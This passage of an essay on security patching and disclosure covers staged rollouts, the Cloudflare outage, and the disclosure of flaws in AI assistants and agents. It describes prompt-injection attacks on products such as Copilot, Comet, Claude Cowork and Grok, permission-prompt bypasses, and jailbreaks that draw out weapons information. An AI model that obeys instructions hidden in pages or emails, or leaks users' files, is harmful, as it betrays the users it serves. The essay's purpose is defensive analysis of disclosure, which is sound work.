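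In production, where a pipeline can reject bad drafts, the results look much better. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes its Defense Factory, which automatically finds, validates and fixes flaws. Lbath and colleagues report that 0.53% of its fixes were later rolled back. This suggests that few fixes broke features, but it is weaker evidence that they are secure, since an incomplete fix gives nobody an obvious reason to undo it. Lbath and colleagues also found that maintainers had merged 69% of the patches from one programme, and that checking patches was the least measured of the tasks they reviewed. For now, a vendor in a hurry should let a model write the draft and the extra tests, but have somebody who knows the code decide whether the draft removes the cause of the flaw.

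### Testing, staged release and a way back

Operators have had to decide how soon to install patches for decades. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, pointed out that installing a patch too early risks instability from its bugs, while installing it too late risks a break-in. LWN's *When should one apply security patches?* explains that they put the best time to patch at the point where the expected cost of a failed update, which falls as other people discover the bad patches, equals the expected cost of an attack, which rises. According to Adam Shostack, one of the researchers, their data showed that vendors eventually replaced about one patch in six, mostly within about 30 days.

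That was a fair reason to wait a few weeks in 2002, but it is a poor one for an exposed system now that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a patch within hours. A staged release provides much of the benefit of waiting in far less time. The vendor sends the update to a small share of systems, checks for problems, and then sends it to the rest.

Suppose a vendor has 100,000 customers' machines to update and a 5% chance that the patch breaks every machine it reaches. If it updates them all at once, the expected number of broken machines is 5,000. If it updates 1% of them a day before the rest, and this reveals a bad patch 80% of the time, the expected number falls to 1,040. But the other 99,000 machines stay vulnerable for a day longer. If attackers break into 0.1% of unpatched machines a day, the delay leads to 99 break-ins, so waiting is worthwhile unless a break-in is more than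 40 times as bad as a broken machine. If they break into 2% a day, the delay leads to 1,980 break-ins, and the vendor should wait only if a break-in is less than twice as bad. Shortening the trial to an hour would reduce the 1,980 break-ins to about 83 and would still catch a patch that crashes machines immediately.

Cloudflare learned the value of such a trial on 5 December 2025, while trying to protect customers from React2Shell, a critical flaw in React. Its traffic filter held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers began raising this limit to one megabyte through a system that releases changes gradually. During the rollout they noticed that an internal testing tool did not support the larger size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off.

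They did this through a different system, which sends changes to every server within seconds. The command to disable the tool's rules triggered code that nobody had used on rules of that type before. On the company's older servers, the code tried to read a result that no longer existed and failed. Websites using those servers and Cloudflare's standard set of rules returned errors for nearly every request. The outage began at 08:47 UTC, automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50, and service returned at 09:12. It affected customers who accounted for 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles.

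The outage came from a side task that could have waited until the afternoon, not from the larger buffer, which was the urgent part of the work. If the engineers had sent the side task's change to 1% of servers first, it would have affected about 0.28% of traffic, and the alerts might well have caught it within minutes, since affected sites failed almost completely. Cloudflare had already had an outage of over two hours on 18 November, after another security-related change spread across its whole network. It was working on releasing such changes gradually but had not finished, and it made this a top priority in a plan called "Fail Small".

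Cloudflare also plans to let more of its systems "fail open", so that a broken filter lets traffic through instead of blocking it. This keeps websites running but removes their protection just as someone is updating it to counter a threat. A shop might accept that risk to avoid an outage, but a hospital probably shouldn't accept it for its records system.

Rolling back a bad security patch has a similar drawback, because it restores the flaw after the patch has revealed it to attackers. The vendor should therefore be able to restore the old version with the vulnerable feature switched off. It should test this in advance, because the code that failed at Cloudflare was itself an emergency switch.

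### Hosted models, released weights and filters

The company behind a hosted AI model has no patch gap, but a bad change can break the service for everyone at once. The company should send a small share of requests to the new version first and keep the old one ready. If it lets business customers stay on an older version because their own software depends on it, the flaw will remain there until they switch.

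When a model's weights have been downloaded, each operator has to install the corrected model and repeat any extra training they gave the old one. An operator whose users are losing files has a good reason to do that, but someone who downloaded the model to misuse it does not and can keep the old copy forever, so no patch fully removes the flaw. The developer therefore has to do most of its testing before release, whereas the developer of a hosted model can still catch some mistakes afterwards.

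For a hosted model, the fastest change short of switching something off is usually to add a filter that blocks requests showing signs of the attack. Engineers can do this in hours, but the filter will also block some legitimate requests. Take the earlier agent, which people run a million times a day. In 100 of those runs it encounters a hidden instruction, and in about 15 it emails out private files. Suppose also that only 10,000 runs a day involve both an outside web page and access to email, and that these include all 100 attacks.

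| Response | Legitimate requests affected a day | Expected thefts a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 |
| Filter on all requests: catches 95% of attacks, 1% false alarms | 9,999 | 0.75 |
| Looser filter on all requests: catches 80%, 0.1% false alarms | 1,000 | 3 |
| The 95% filter, only on the 10,000 risky runs | 99 | 0.75 |
| No email access in the 10,000 risky runs | 9,900 | 0 |

A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary requests would, if used on everything, block about 700 legitimate requests for each theft it prevents, because attacks are so rare. That would disturb slightly more people than turning off email in the risky runs, which would stop the thefts completely. If the same filter is used only in those runs, it blocks about seven legitimate requests per theft prevented. So the company should first turn off email in the risky runs, then restore it there with the filter once the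 filter is ready.

The filter will become less effective as attackers adapt. If each new wording has an independent 5% chance of getting past it, an attacker who tries 45 wordings has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A lasting fix would change what the agent can do, for example by requiring the user to approve any email to a new address.

The company could also retrain the model to ignore instructions in web pages. Retraining takes longer and may change how the model behaves elsewhere. For example, the model might ignore a recipe's steps when a user has asked it to follow them. Small changes of this kind are hard to detect. If the model's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 90% to 89%, a million daily runs would produce 10,000 more failures each day. But the company would need about 15,000 test tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5%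 significance level.

### Tests that a rushed fix should never skip

Vendors in a hurry can postpone many tasks, such as tidying the code or measuring small changes in speed. The checks in the table are worth keeping even when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Vendors can automate most of the work and run several of the checks at the same time.

| Check | Library | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
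| Try the original attack on the old and new versions | The finder's file crashes only the old one | Repeat the hidden instruction about 300 times on the new one |
| Try variations | Send overlong names to the neighbouring functions | Reword the instruction and hide it in emails and documents |
| Compare normal behaviour | Open thousands of ordinary files in both versions | Replay ordinary requests and count refusals |
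| Run a small trial | Install the patch on a few working systems | Send 1% of requests to the new version |
| Practise going back | Restore the old version with the risky function off | Restore the old model with email access off |

The first check needs the old version because an attack that fails on both versions may only mean that the test setup is wrong. Running the real attack is also much better than judging a patch by how closely it resembles a known good one. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) warns that without such a test, a patch can give a false sense of safety while the flaw remains exploitable.

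Developers are most likely to skip comparing the program's normal behaviour, since their existing tests seem to cover it. When Shen and colleagues dropped only this check, a comparison of results on harmless inputs, the share of patches that passed rose by about eight percentage points, even though the remaining checks included each project's own tests. They compared each patch with a known correct fix, which a vendor in an emergency does not have. The vendor can instead compare the patched program with the old version and have an engineer review every difference, since a correct patch will change some results on purpose.

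A company can test a filter on live traffic by having it record what it would block without blocking anything. At a million requests a day, an hour-long test covers about 42,000 requests. A filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 400 of them, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about a tenth of its value and to see which users the filter would affect. If attackers are stealing files during that hour, the company should keep email access off until the filter is ready.

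## Disclosing model and agent flaws that no patch fully removes

Keeping email off protects the agent's users while engineers test the filter. Once they turn email back on, the filter will still miss some attacks, even if the company tells the researcher that the problem is fixed. The researcher promised to publish when a fix was ready, and now has to decide whether the filter counts as one.

A disclosure deadline works best when a fix makes publication much safer. A length check does that for the library, because an updated copy rejects the overlong name however an attacker sends it. Most fixes for prompt injection and jailbreaks only make an attack harder, so publication may never become safe.

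### Why blocked attacks come back

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream of words. Developers train it to give some of those words more authority than others, but the training only makes it less likely to obey instructions planted in the page, an attack called prompt injection. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into forms meant for names. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. Language models still lack such a strict separation. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that lists common security flaws, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Jailbreaks exploit a related weakness. A model learns to refuse from examples, so it may answer a harmful request that resembles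 none of them.

The same attacks therefore keep returning in new products. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recounts in *The Summer of Johann* that the researcher Johann Rehberger published one report a day in August 2025 on tools with prompt injection flaws, and had covered ten tools by the middle of the month. Almost a year later, four teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days, and in *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) traced all four attacks to one underlying flaw.

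Jailbreaks built on one company's model can also work on another's. In 2023, Andy Zou and three colleagues built jailbreaks on models anyone could download and tried them on commercial models whose internals they couldn't see. The jailbreaks worked on up to 84% of harmful requests to OpenAI's models and 66% to Google's, but on only about 2% to Anthropic's.

Attackers already know about prompt injection. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes real scam emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. Even Alibaba Cloud used the technique. As part of its anti-abuse measures, it inserted requests for local data into content that visiting AI agents read, and it promised to stop after it was caught (The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026)). Keeping quiet about prompt injection in general therefore protects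 nobody, and only the method that works on a particular product may still be secret.

The earlier loss model gives a rough idea of what that secret is worth. In that example, the loss from publication fell from 200 to 20 once the patch was ready. Suppose instead that the vendor blocks the reported wording on day 3, which lowers the loss to 120, and can do nothing more. If attackers find 10% of such flaws a week, publishing everything leads to an expected loss of about 124 on day 3, 156 on day 30 and 194 on day 90. Never publishing the method costs at most 100. So for a flaw like this, the finder should think harder about what to publish than about when. (The model leaves out what other developers learn from a published method, which is the main reason to release one.)

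### What a vendor can mean by "fixed"

The vendor may mean that it has blocked the reported example. That is worth doing at once, since other people may have copied the exact wording. The finder can check the block by resending the example, but a reworded version may still work.

The vendor may instead mean that attacks now succeed less often. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, Anthropic puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 1% after its defences. How reassuring that rate is depends on how attackers deliver the malicious instruction. A thief who needs one particular person's files may have to try many times and could well be noticed, but one who emails the instruction to 10,000 people whose assistants read their mail can expect about 100 successes on the first day.

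A success rate also depends on which attacks the testers tried. If the vendor measured it with a fixed list of old attacks, it will probably be lower than the rate an attacker who adapts would achieve. The vendor should say whether its testers could change their wording after each failure.

The third possible meaning of "fixed" is that a successful attack can no longer do much harm. Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. If the vendor removes any one of these, an attacker who tricks the model still can't steal private data. This is the best meaning of "fixed" because it doesn't rely on the model resisting every wording of an attack. But removing one also makes the product less useful, which is presumably why vendors so often settle for a lower rate of successful attacks.

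Such limits can fail too. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts how data can leave a conversation. The security company Check Point found that web pages previewed inside ChatGPT could open a pop-up window that escaped those restrictions, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). Steps that ask the user for permission can also be bypassed. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a flaw that did this in all six products.

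But a hole in a limit is an ordinary bug that engineers can close on a definite day, as OpenAI did with the pop-up hole on 18 September. The finder can therefore split a report in two and set a normal deadline, such as 30 days, for fixing the hole. The model's tendency to obey strangers gets no deadline, because none could be met. The finder can describe that part publicly as soon as users can act on it, but withhold the exact wording.

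### Nine cases from report to publication

Most of the dates in the table come from the finders or vendors themselves. Those for EchoLeak and Grok come from news reports.

| Case | Vendor told | First fix | Details public | State of the flaw at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's training data | 30 August 2023 | No date announced | 28 November 2023 | Similar requests still worked |
| Ray, attacked in "ShadowRay" | 2023 | None, because the vendor disputed the flaw | November 2023 | Open and under attack |
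| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Patched |
| Comet browser | 25 July 2025 | 27 July 2025, incomplete | 20 August 2025 | Seemed patched but was not |
| ChatGPT Agent | Probably July 2025 | Within one business day | 12 September 2025, in outline | Patched |
| Claude Cowork | October 2025, for an earlier product | After publication | 14 January 2026 | Open |
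| Grok | June 2026 | None by 20 August 2026 | August 2026 | Open |
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | By September 2026 | 18 September 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Patched |
| Plugin4Shell in four coding agents | By September 2026 | Two of the four by 21 September 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Open in two products |

**ChatGPT's training data.** In July 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that an odd, repetitive request made ChatGPT output passages from its training data, some of which included people's contact details. About $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 distinct passages. They told OpenAI, waited 90 days and then published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They distinguished the exploit, which a company can block by refusing the request, from the vulnerability, which is the model's memorisation of the text. Ninety days was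 plenty of time to block the exploit but probably didn't help OpenAI fix the vulnerability. Journalists at Engadget still got some private details out of ChatGPT after publication. Neither the wait nor the publication seems to have done serious harm, but the evidence is thin because only OpenAI could search its logs for people using the exploit.

**EchoLeak.** Instructions in a single email could make Microsoft's office assistant send out company data without the recipient clicking on anything. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, explains that the attack combined several bypasses, including one that evaded the classifier Microsoft had trained to catch such instructions. Researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The patch therefore took at least 90 days, counting from January 31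 to May 1.

This was slow for a service that Microsoft could update without its customers' help. At a discovery rate of 10% a week, attackers would have had a 74% chance of finding the flaw in that time. But Microsoft said that nobody had accessed customers' data (Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*). Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but it also has the logs, so the delay was risky but probably did no harm. The patch didn't end the problem. In August 2026, another hidden input made the same assistant reveal a password.

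**Comet.** The browser maker Brave found that text hidden in a social media comment could make the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser take over the user's Perplexity account. The user only had to ask for a summary of the page. According to Chaikin and Kaul Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, Perplexity shipped a fix two days after the report, and Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. On 11 August, Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice that it would publish. It tested again on 13 August, concluded that the flaw seemed patched, and published a step-by-step account on 20 August. Tests after publication showed that similar attacks still worked.

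Perplexity was right to ship a fast, incomplete fix, since doing so did users no harm and Brave could test it. Brave published a little hastily. One more round of tests with different wordings might have shown that the fix was incomplete before the attack steps were public, and a warning without the steps would have told Comet's users all they needed to know. Brave was developing a competing assistant at the time, which gave it both a commercial reason to publish and a good understanding of the problem. Its account mentions no victims. In October, Brave found that instructions hidden in screenshots also worked on Comet, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*.

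CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers found two ordinary software flaws and at first thought them useless to attackers because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) states that the company fixed the problem within one business day.

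OpenAI doesn't say which part it repaired, but it was most likely the software flaws, since nobody can retrain and test a model in a day. If so, one definite repair broke the whole chain, although the agent could still be hijacked in other ways. The speed apparently did no harm, and the testers' private channel to OpenAI's engineers must have helped. An outside researcher who reported only the two software flaws might have waited much longer for an answer, since even CAISI judged them harmless at first.

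Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, on 12 January 2026. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor showed that invisible text in a document could make Cowork upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork could send data to only a few places, but Anthropic's own service was one of them. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* credits Rehberger with finding the underlying flaw in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and says Anthropic acknowledged the flaw but did not fix it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) places the original flaw in Claude Code instead. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a second test, Claude Opus 4.5 also leaked files, although it was better at resisting such instructions.

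Attackers learned little from the article published two days after Cowork's launch, because Rehberger had described the method publicly in October, but Cowork's users learned a lot. Anthropic had advised them to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while also promoting it as a way to tidy up their desktops. Anthropic was responsible for the delay, since it had at least ten weeks to fix a known flaw before exposing new users to it. After publication, it was updating Cowork to restrict access to files, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. PromptArmor demonstrated a theft but did not report a real one, so the evidence of harm is weak here too.

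**ShadowRay.** The clearest evidence that delay did harm comes from Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work across many computers. In 2023, researchers reported that one part of Ray would run any code it received without requiring a password, a flaw unrelated to how models read text. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, fixed several other reported flaws but disputed this one because it had designed Ray to run only inside networks that the operator trusts. The flaw's CVE was marked as disputed, and some security scanners skip such entries, so many operators had no warning.

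In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using the flaw since at least September 2023 to steal passwords and keys and to mine cryptocurrency on victims' machines. The attacks began before the flaw became public in November 2023, so publication did not start them. Anyscale was partly right, since operators who followed its instructions were safe. But thousands had not followed them, and in November 2025 Oligo described a new wave of attacks using the same flaw. A disclosure deadline does little when the vendor thinks there is nothing to fix. In that case, the finder should warn operators directly and early, and tell them which setting protects them.

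A researcher at the security company Adversa found that a web page could make Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company, send out a user's chats. The company had known since June 2026, but the attack still worked when Ars Technica reported it in August, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). Chats had been exposed for at least seven weeks, long enough that the researcher was right to warn users. However, publishing how the attack works also gave thieves a method they could still use.

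Plugin4Shell is probably the most serious AI-system flaw of late 2026. It affected the four most widely used coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. These agents install plugins from marketplaces, which tie each plugin to one reviewed version of its code. The agents requested that version but never checked that they had received it, so whoever controlled the plugin's source could substitute other code and run it on the user's machine without a click. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* calls this the first supply chain vulnerability of AI agents. That claim seems overstated, because AIR, which sells protection against such attacks, had earlier described how 925 agent add-ons could be hijacked through their source.

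Unlike prompt injection, the flaw has a complete fix: one line of code that compares what arrived with what the agent asked for. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reported four days after publication that Anthropic and OpenAI had patched it, Microsoft had not, and Google never would, because it was retiring the Gemini CLI. Waiting longer to publish would not have helped Google's users, who could protect themselves only by removing plugins or changing tools. Copilot's users had more to lose from early publication, but it is not yet clear whether attackers exploited the flaw before Microsoft patched it.

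### Telling several labs at once

Plugin4Shell affected four vendors and GhostApproval affected six. The Grok method also got past the safety rules of Google's Gemini. For shared flaws, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks finders to report separately to each affected company. It also asks them not to tell third parties about a flaw in Anthropic's systems without Anthropic's written notice, but Anthropic promises never to restrict reports about similar flaws elsewhere. A finder can therefore report OpenAI's version of a flaw to OpenAI without breaching Anthropic's policy. Jailbreaks and security flaws go to different addresses, so an attack that uses both may need two reports to the same company.

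A few labs can keep a secret much more easily than the many parties to the PHP embargo could. If each party has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking on any day, as assumed earlier, five labs that hold a secret for 30 days have about a 1.5% chance of a leak. Labs with hosted models also don't need to release their fixes together, since outsiders can't compare the versions. Each should block the attack as soon as it can and delay only its public statement. Makers of coding agents that people install should try to agree on a release day, because the first patch could expose the other agents to attack.

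The arrangement still depends on the labs responding. Piao and colleagues recall that Boucher and colleagues told several companies that invisible characters could fool their language software, but got little response, and most providers did not fix the flaw at the time. One slow or unwilling company should not be able to delay the others. The finder can give all of them the same disclosure date and treat Google's answer on the Gemini CLI as a reason to publish a warning sooner.

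No one can notify every company that has built a product on an affected model, but the model's provider knows its customers and should pass the warning on to them.

### Publishing part of a finding

Disclosers can publish useful information about a flaw without giving full instructions for exploiting it. OpenAI described the effect and success rate of CAISI's attack but not the steps. The research organisation FAR.AI names the models and their results. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts.

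The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released results with the platforms' names removed. In the spring of 2026, its staff posed as ordinary users and got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce feasible plans for a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid, in under 12 hours each. GAO finished the report in October and published it on 18 November. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) notes that GAO's summary labels the platforms A to D.

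| What comes out | Who benefits | What attackers gain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of attack and its effect | Users who can switch something off, and developers who can test their own products | A direction to search in | ChatGPT Agent |
| Named results without the method | Customers and regulators who compare products | The name of the weakest model | FAR.AI's leaderboard |
| Results without names | Legislators who want to know whether a problem exists | Almost nothing | GAO's tests |
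| The full method, after notice to the labs | Researchers and every developer | A recipe for any product that still has the flaw | ChatGPT's training data |

Hiding the models' names does very little to prevent attacks, because an attacker can try four chatbots in an afternoon. It also spares the worst of the four companies embarrassment, and embarrassment is much of what makes publication effective. Naming the models and withholding the prompts seems better as a general rule.

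A description of the attack can reveal more than its author intends. As with a leaking embargo, the finder can test for this by giving a current model the draft announcement and asking it to reproduce the attack on a test account. If the model succeeds, the announcement needs to be vaguer or wait until after the fix.

### Jailbreaks that could help someone make a weapon

People disagree most about disclosing jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological, chemical or similar weapons. Users who learn that an assistant leaks files can remove the files, but knowing a jailbreak prompt wouldn't protect anyone from a pandemic it helped cause. The damage could also be enormous and permanent. Publishing the prompt looks like a bad idea under Swire's test, which is whether disclosure helps defenders more than attackers.

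There are good arguments for publishing these flaws openly. When Zou and colleagues published their jailbreak method in full, after warning the companies, they argued that it was simple, resembled earlier published work, and was something any determined team would find anyway. Published attacks also teach developers outside the few labs that get private warnings how to defend their models. Piao and colleagues cite critics who accuse AI vendors of relying on "security through obscurity", or hoping nobody will notice a weakness.

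Openness also lets other people check the claim. A finder who says that a model gave "dangerous" instructions may be wrong, because the answer may contain mistakes or repeat textbook material. Many finders also sell security tests and benefit from alarming results. In September 2026, for example, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, had got two Kimi models from the Chinese lab Moonshot to explain how to make biological weapons (Vallance, 2026, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*). Mindgard had found the jailbreaks in July, and Moonshot was still reviewing them. Readers could not judge from the report how useful the instructions would have been.

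Much of the dispute depends on how hard it is to find another jailbreak. If a new one costs $300, hiding a particular prompt hardly slows a terrorist group with money and patience, though it may stop somebody who would only copy and paste. Cisco's researchers got biological weapons information out of major chatbots within five messages and found no model fully resistant, according to Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. A working jailbreak is rare for a model that holds up under weeks of expert testing, and publishing it would give attackers something they could not easily get. Secrecy is therefore most useful for the best-defended models. For the weakest ones, publishing a prompt adds little to what attackers can already do, but because jailbreaks are so easy to find, it also tells the public little more than a report naming the model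 and the result would.

Private testing can also do some of what publication is meant to do. From May to August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on many forbidden requests, in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers accounts that its enforcement system would not ban, unreleased prototypes, and versions of the models without some guardrails. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change its products, its enforcement and the training of its classifiers. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have caught a real attacker.

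That is the two partners' own verdict, and outsiders can't check it without the prompts. It also applies to a company that invited the testers in. Private reports put much less pressure on a company that ignores them, and the threat of publishing results that name the company may be the only way to get it to act.

For weapons-related jailbreaks, the finder should therefore give the full method to the affected labs and to a government testing centre such as CAISI or UK AISI, which can confirm that the model's answers are dangerous without publishing them. The finder can tell the public the model's name, the date, the kind of weapon, the time or money the jailbreak took, and whether the company responded. The finder can also publish a hash of the prompt, as Anthropic does for software flaws, to prove later that they had it. The hash has to cover a long report or include some random text, because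 anyone can guess a short prompt and check whether its hash matches.

The jailbreak prompt itself should stay private while the model is in use. For a hosted model, that may be a year or two. Researchers could then study the prompt with little risk, provided it fails on the model's successors. For a model that people have downloaded, the finder may never be able to publish the prompt safely.

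## Warning the public before everything is known

Users can protect themselves from most flaws if warned, so the vendor has to decide what to tell them while its engineers are still working out what happened. Weapons jailbreaks are an exception, because the public can't act on a warning.

### What each part of a warning gives away

The table runs from the least revealing content to the most.

| What comes out | What defenders can do with it | What attackers learn |
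|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists somewhere | Put staff on call and practise updating quickly | Somebody's search succeeded |
| The product's name | Find their copies, and stop using them if the data are sensitive enough | Where to search |
| What users should do | Protect themselves before a fix exists | Often, which feature has the flaw |
| Signs of attack, such as a pattern in a log | Find out whether somebody has already broken in | Which of their tools to replace |
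| The technical cause | Write their own protections and check similar products | Most of what they need to build an exploit |
| Exploit code | Test whether a fix works | A finished tool |

The order is approximate, because advice to switch off one obscure setting can reveal more than a vague account of the cause. Signs of attack are often safe to release early because they mainly help attackers who already have the method. Those attackers can change their tools within minutes, but they can't easily remove old entries from a victim's logs.

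A warning is hardest to justify when users can do nothing about the flaw, but they can usually stop using the product, keep new data out of it or watch for fraud. Operators can also prepare for a patch, as some did when news of the PHP flaws leaked. When no one can do anything, a warning is still worth issuing if attacks have begun or rumours are already sending people to the wrong remedy, but otherwise it mostly helps attackers find the flaw.

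Whether an early warning reduces harm depends on how users respond and how long the fix will take. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance each week of finding the leak in the assistant, and a warning would double that to 20%. Over 30 days, the chance that they find it rises from 36% to 62%, so the warning reduces the expected loss only if users promptly remove more than 41% of their files. If the fix will take 90 days, attackers will probably find the leak anyway, and removing 21% is enough. If attackers already have the method, any response helps. A vendor with a slow fix therefore has more reason to warn people early, though vendors in that position tend to want to wait.

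### Project Zero's early notices

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of early, limited notices. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline, but nothing about the flaw itself.

The notices were mainly for companies that build other people's software into their own products. Such a company often learns of a flaw only when the original vendor announces a fix, and its own customers then wait while it prepares an update. If the company knows that a report is open, it can ask the vendor about the report and set aside engineers.

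One objection is that the notices help attackers. Project Zero answered that it would withhold anything it thought would materially help someone find the flaw. It also accepted that some vendors would get unwelcome attention for flaws that only they could fix, but preferred one rule for everyone.

The first objection has become stronger since then. Chainguard found a PHP flaw overnight after hearing only that something was coming, and a notice that names a product gives a similar hint. Suppose each AI scan of a small library has a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw, and a notice raises the number of scans from one a day to ten. Over 90 days, the notice raises the chance of discovery from 9% to 59%. Over 30 days, it raises the chance from 3% to 26%. Project Zero's planned move to a 30-day deadline would therefore make early notices safer. For a product like Windows, which attackers search constantly,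 a notice probably changes very little.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the notices led companies to ship fixes sooner. A fair test would compare how quickly companies shipped fixes for flaws with and without a notice.

### Encryption results that Anthropic published in full

In December 2026, the US government issued a much bigger warning with even less detail. It told the public that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption now in use, but did not say which encryption. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published results about a different kind of encryption, and many people confused the two.

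Most secure websites use older methods, RSA or elliptic curves, to agree on secret keys and prove their identity. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency NIST has approved replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. The main ones are ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

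In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better way to attack a reduced version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. Neither attack put production systems at risk. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June, according to qtonicquantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, and the scheme was publicly withdrawn 17 hours after the paper was published. The decision was less hasty than it looks, because the designers had had weeks to check the mathematics.

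The lattice results were more delicate because companies were already adopting ML-KEM and ML-DSA. On 16 November, Anthropic shared them with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers. It also told the US government. On 30 November, Anthropic published the results and the panel published its verdict.

The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), its running time grows roughly as n^(c·log n), where n is the size of each block in the lattice and c depends on the number of blocks. Making the blocks larger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

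CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which requires c to be more than 15. Both standards use n = 256, whose base-2 logarithm is 8, so ignoring c gives a misleading figure of 256^8, or 2^64, steps, which large computers can manage. The known attacks need far fewer operations than this one and are already infeasible. The standards also get their extra security by adding blocks while keeping n the same.

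The panel still expected somebody to improve the attack soon. It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they can support and design systems that let them replace a method quickly. It also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their models and how hard they had tried to break them. That is a good idea, because operators who have to abandon one method need to know which others have held up. Anthropic had partly done this by reporting that it found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system.

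Some security experts thought Anthropic had made too much of a theoretical result. But reporters had the panel's verdict on the day of publication, and Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, told readers in the headline not to worry. The two weeks of private review seem to have done no harm and prevented much confusion.

### The weaknesses nobody would name

On 2 December, the NSA, which breaks codes and protects US government secrets, issued a statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office. The agencies said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also issued its own notice that day, quoted at length in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). In it, the NSA called the discoveries part of "a significant threat"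 and told operators of the most sensitive government systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography at once. Eight technology companies backed the guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

On Thursday, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the warning was not about the lattice papers, which had been unclear at first. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of a new and valid discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer.

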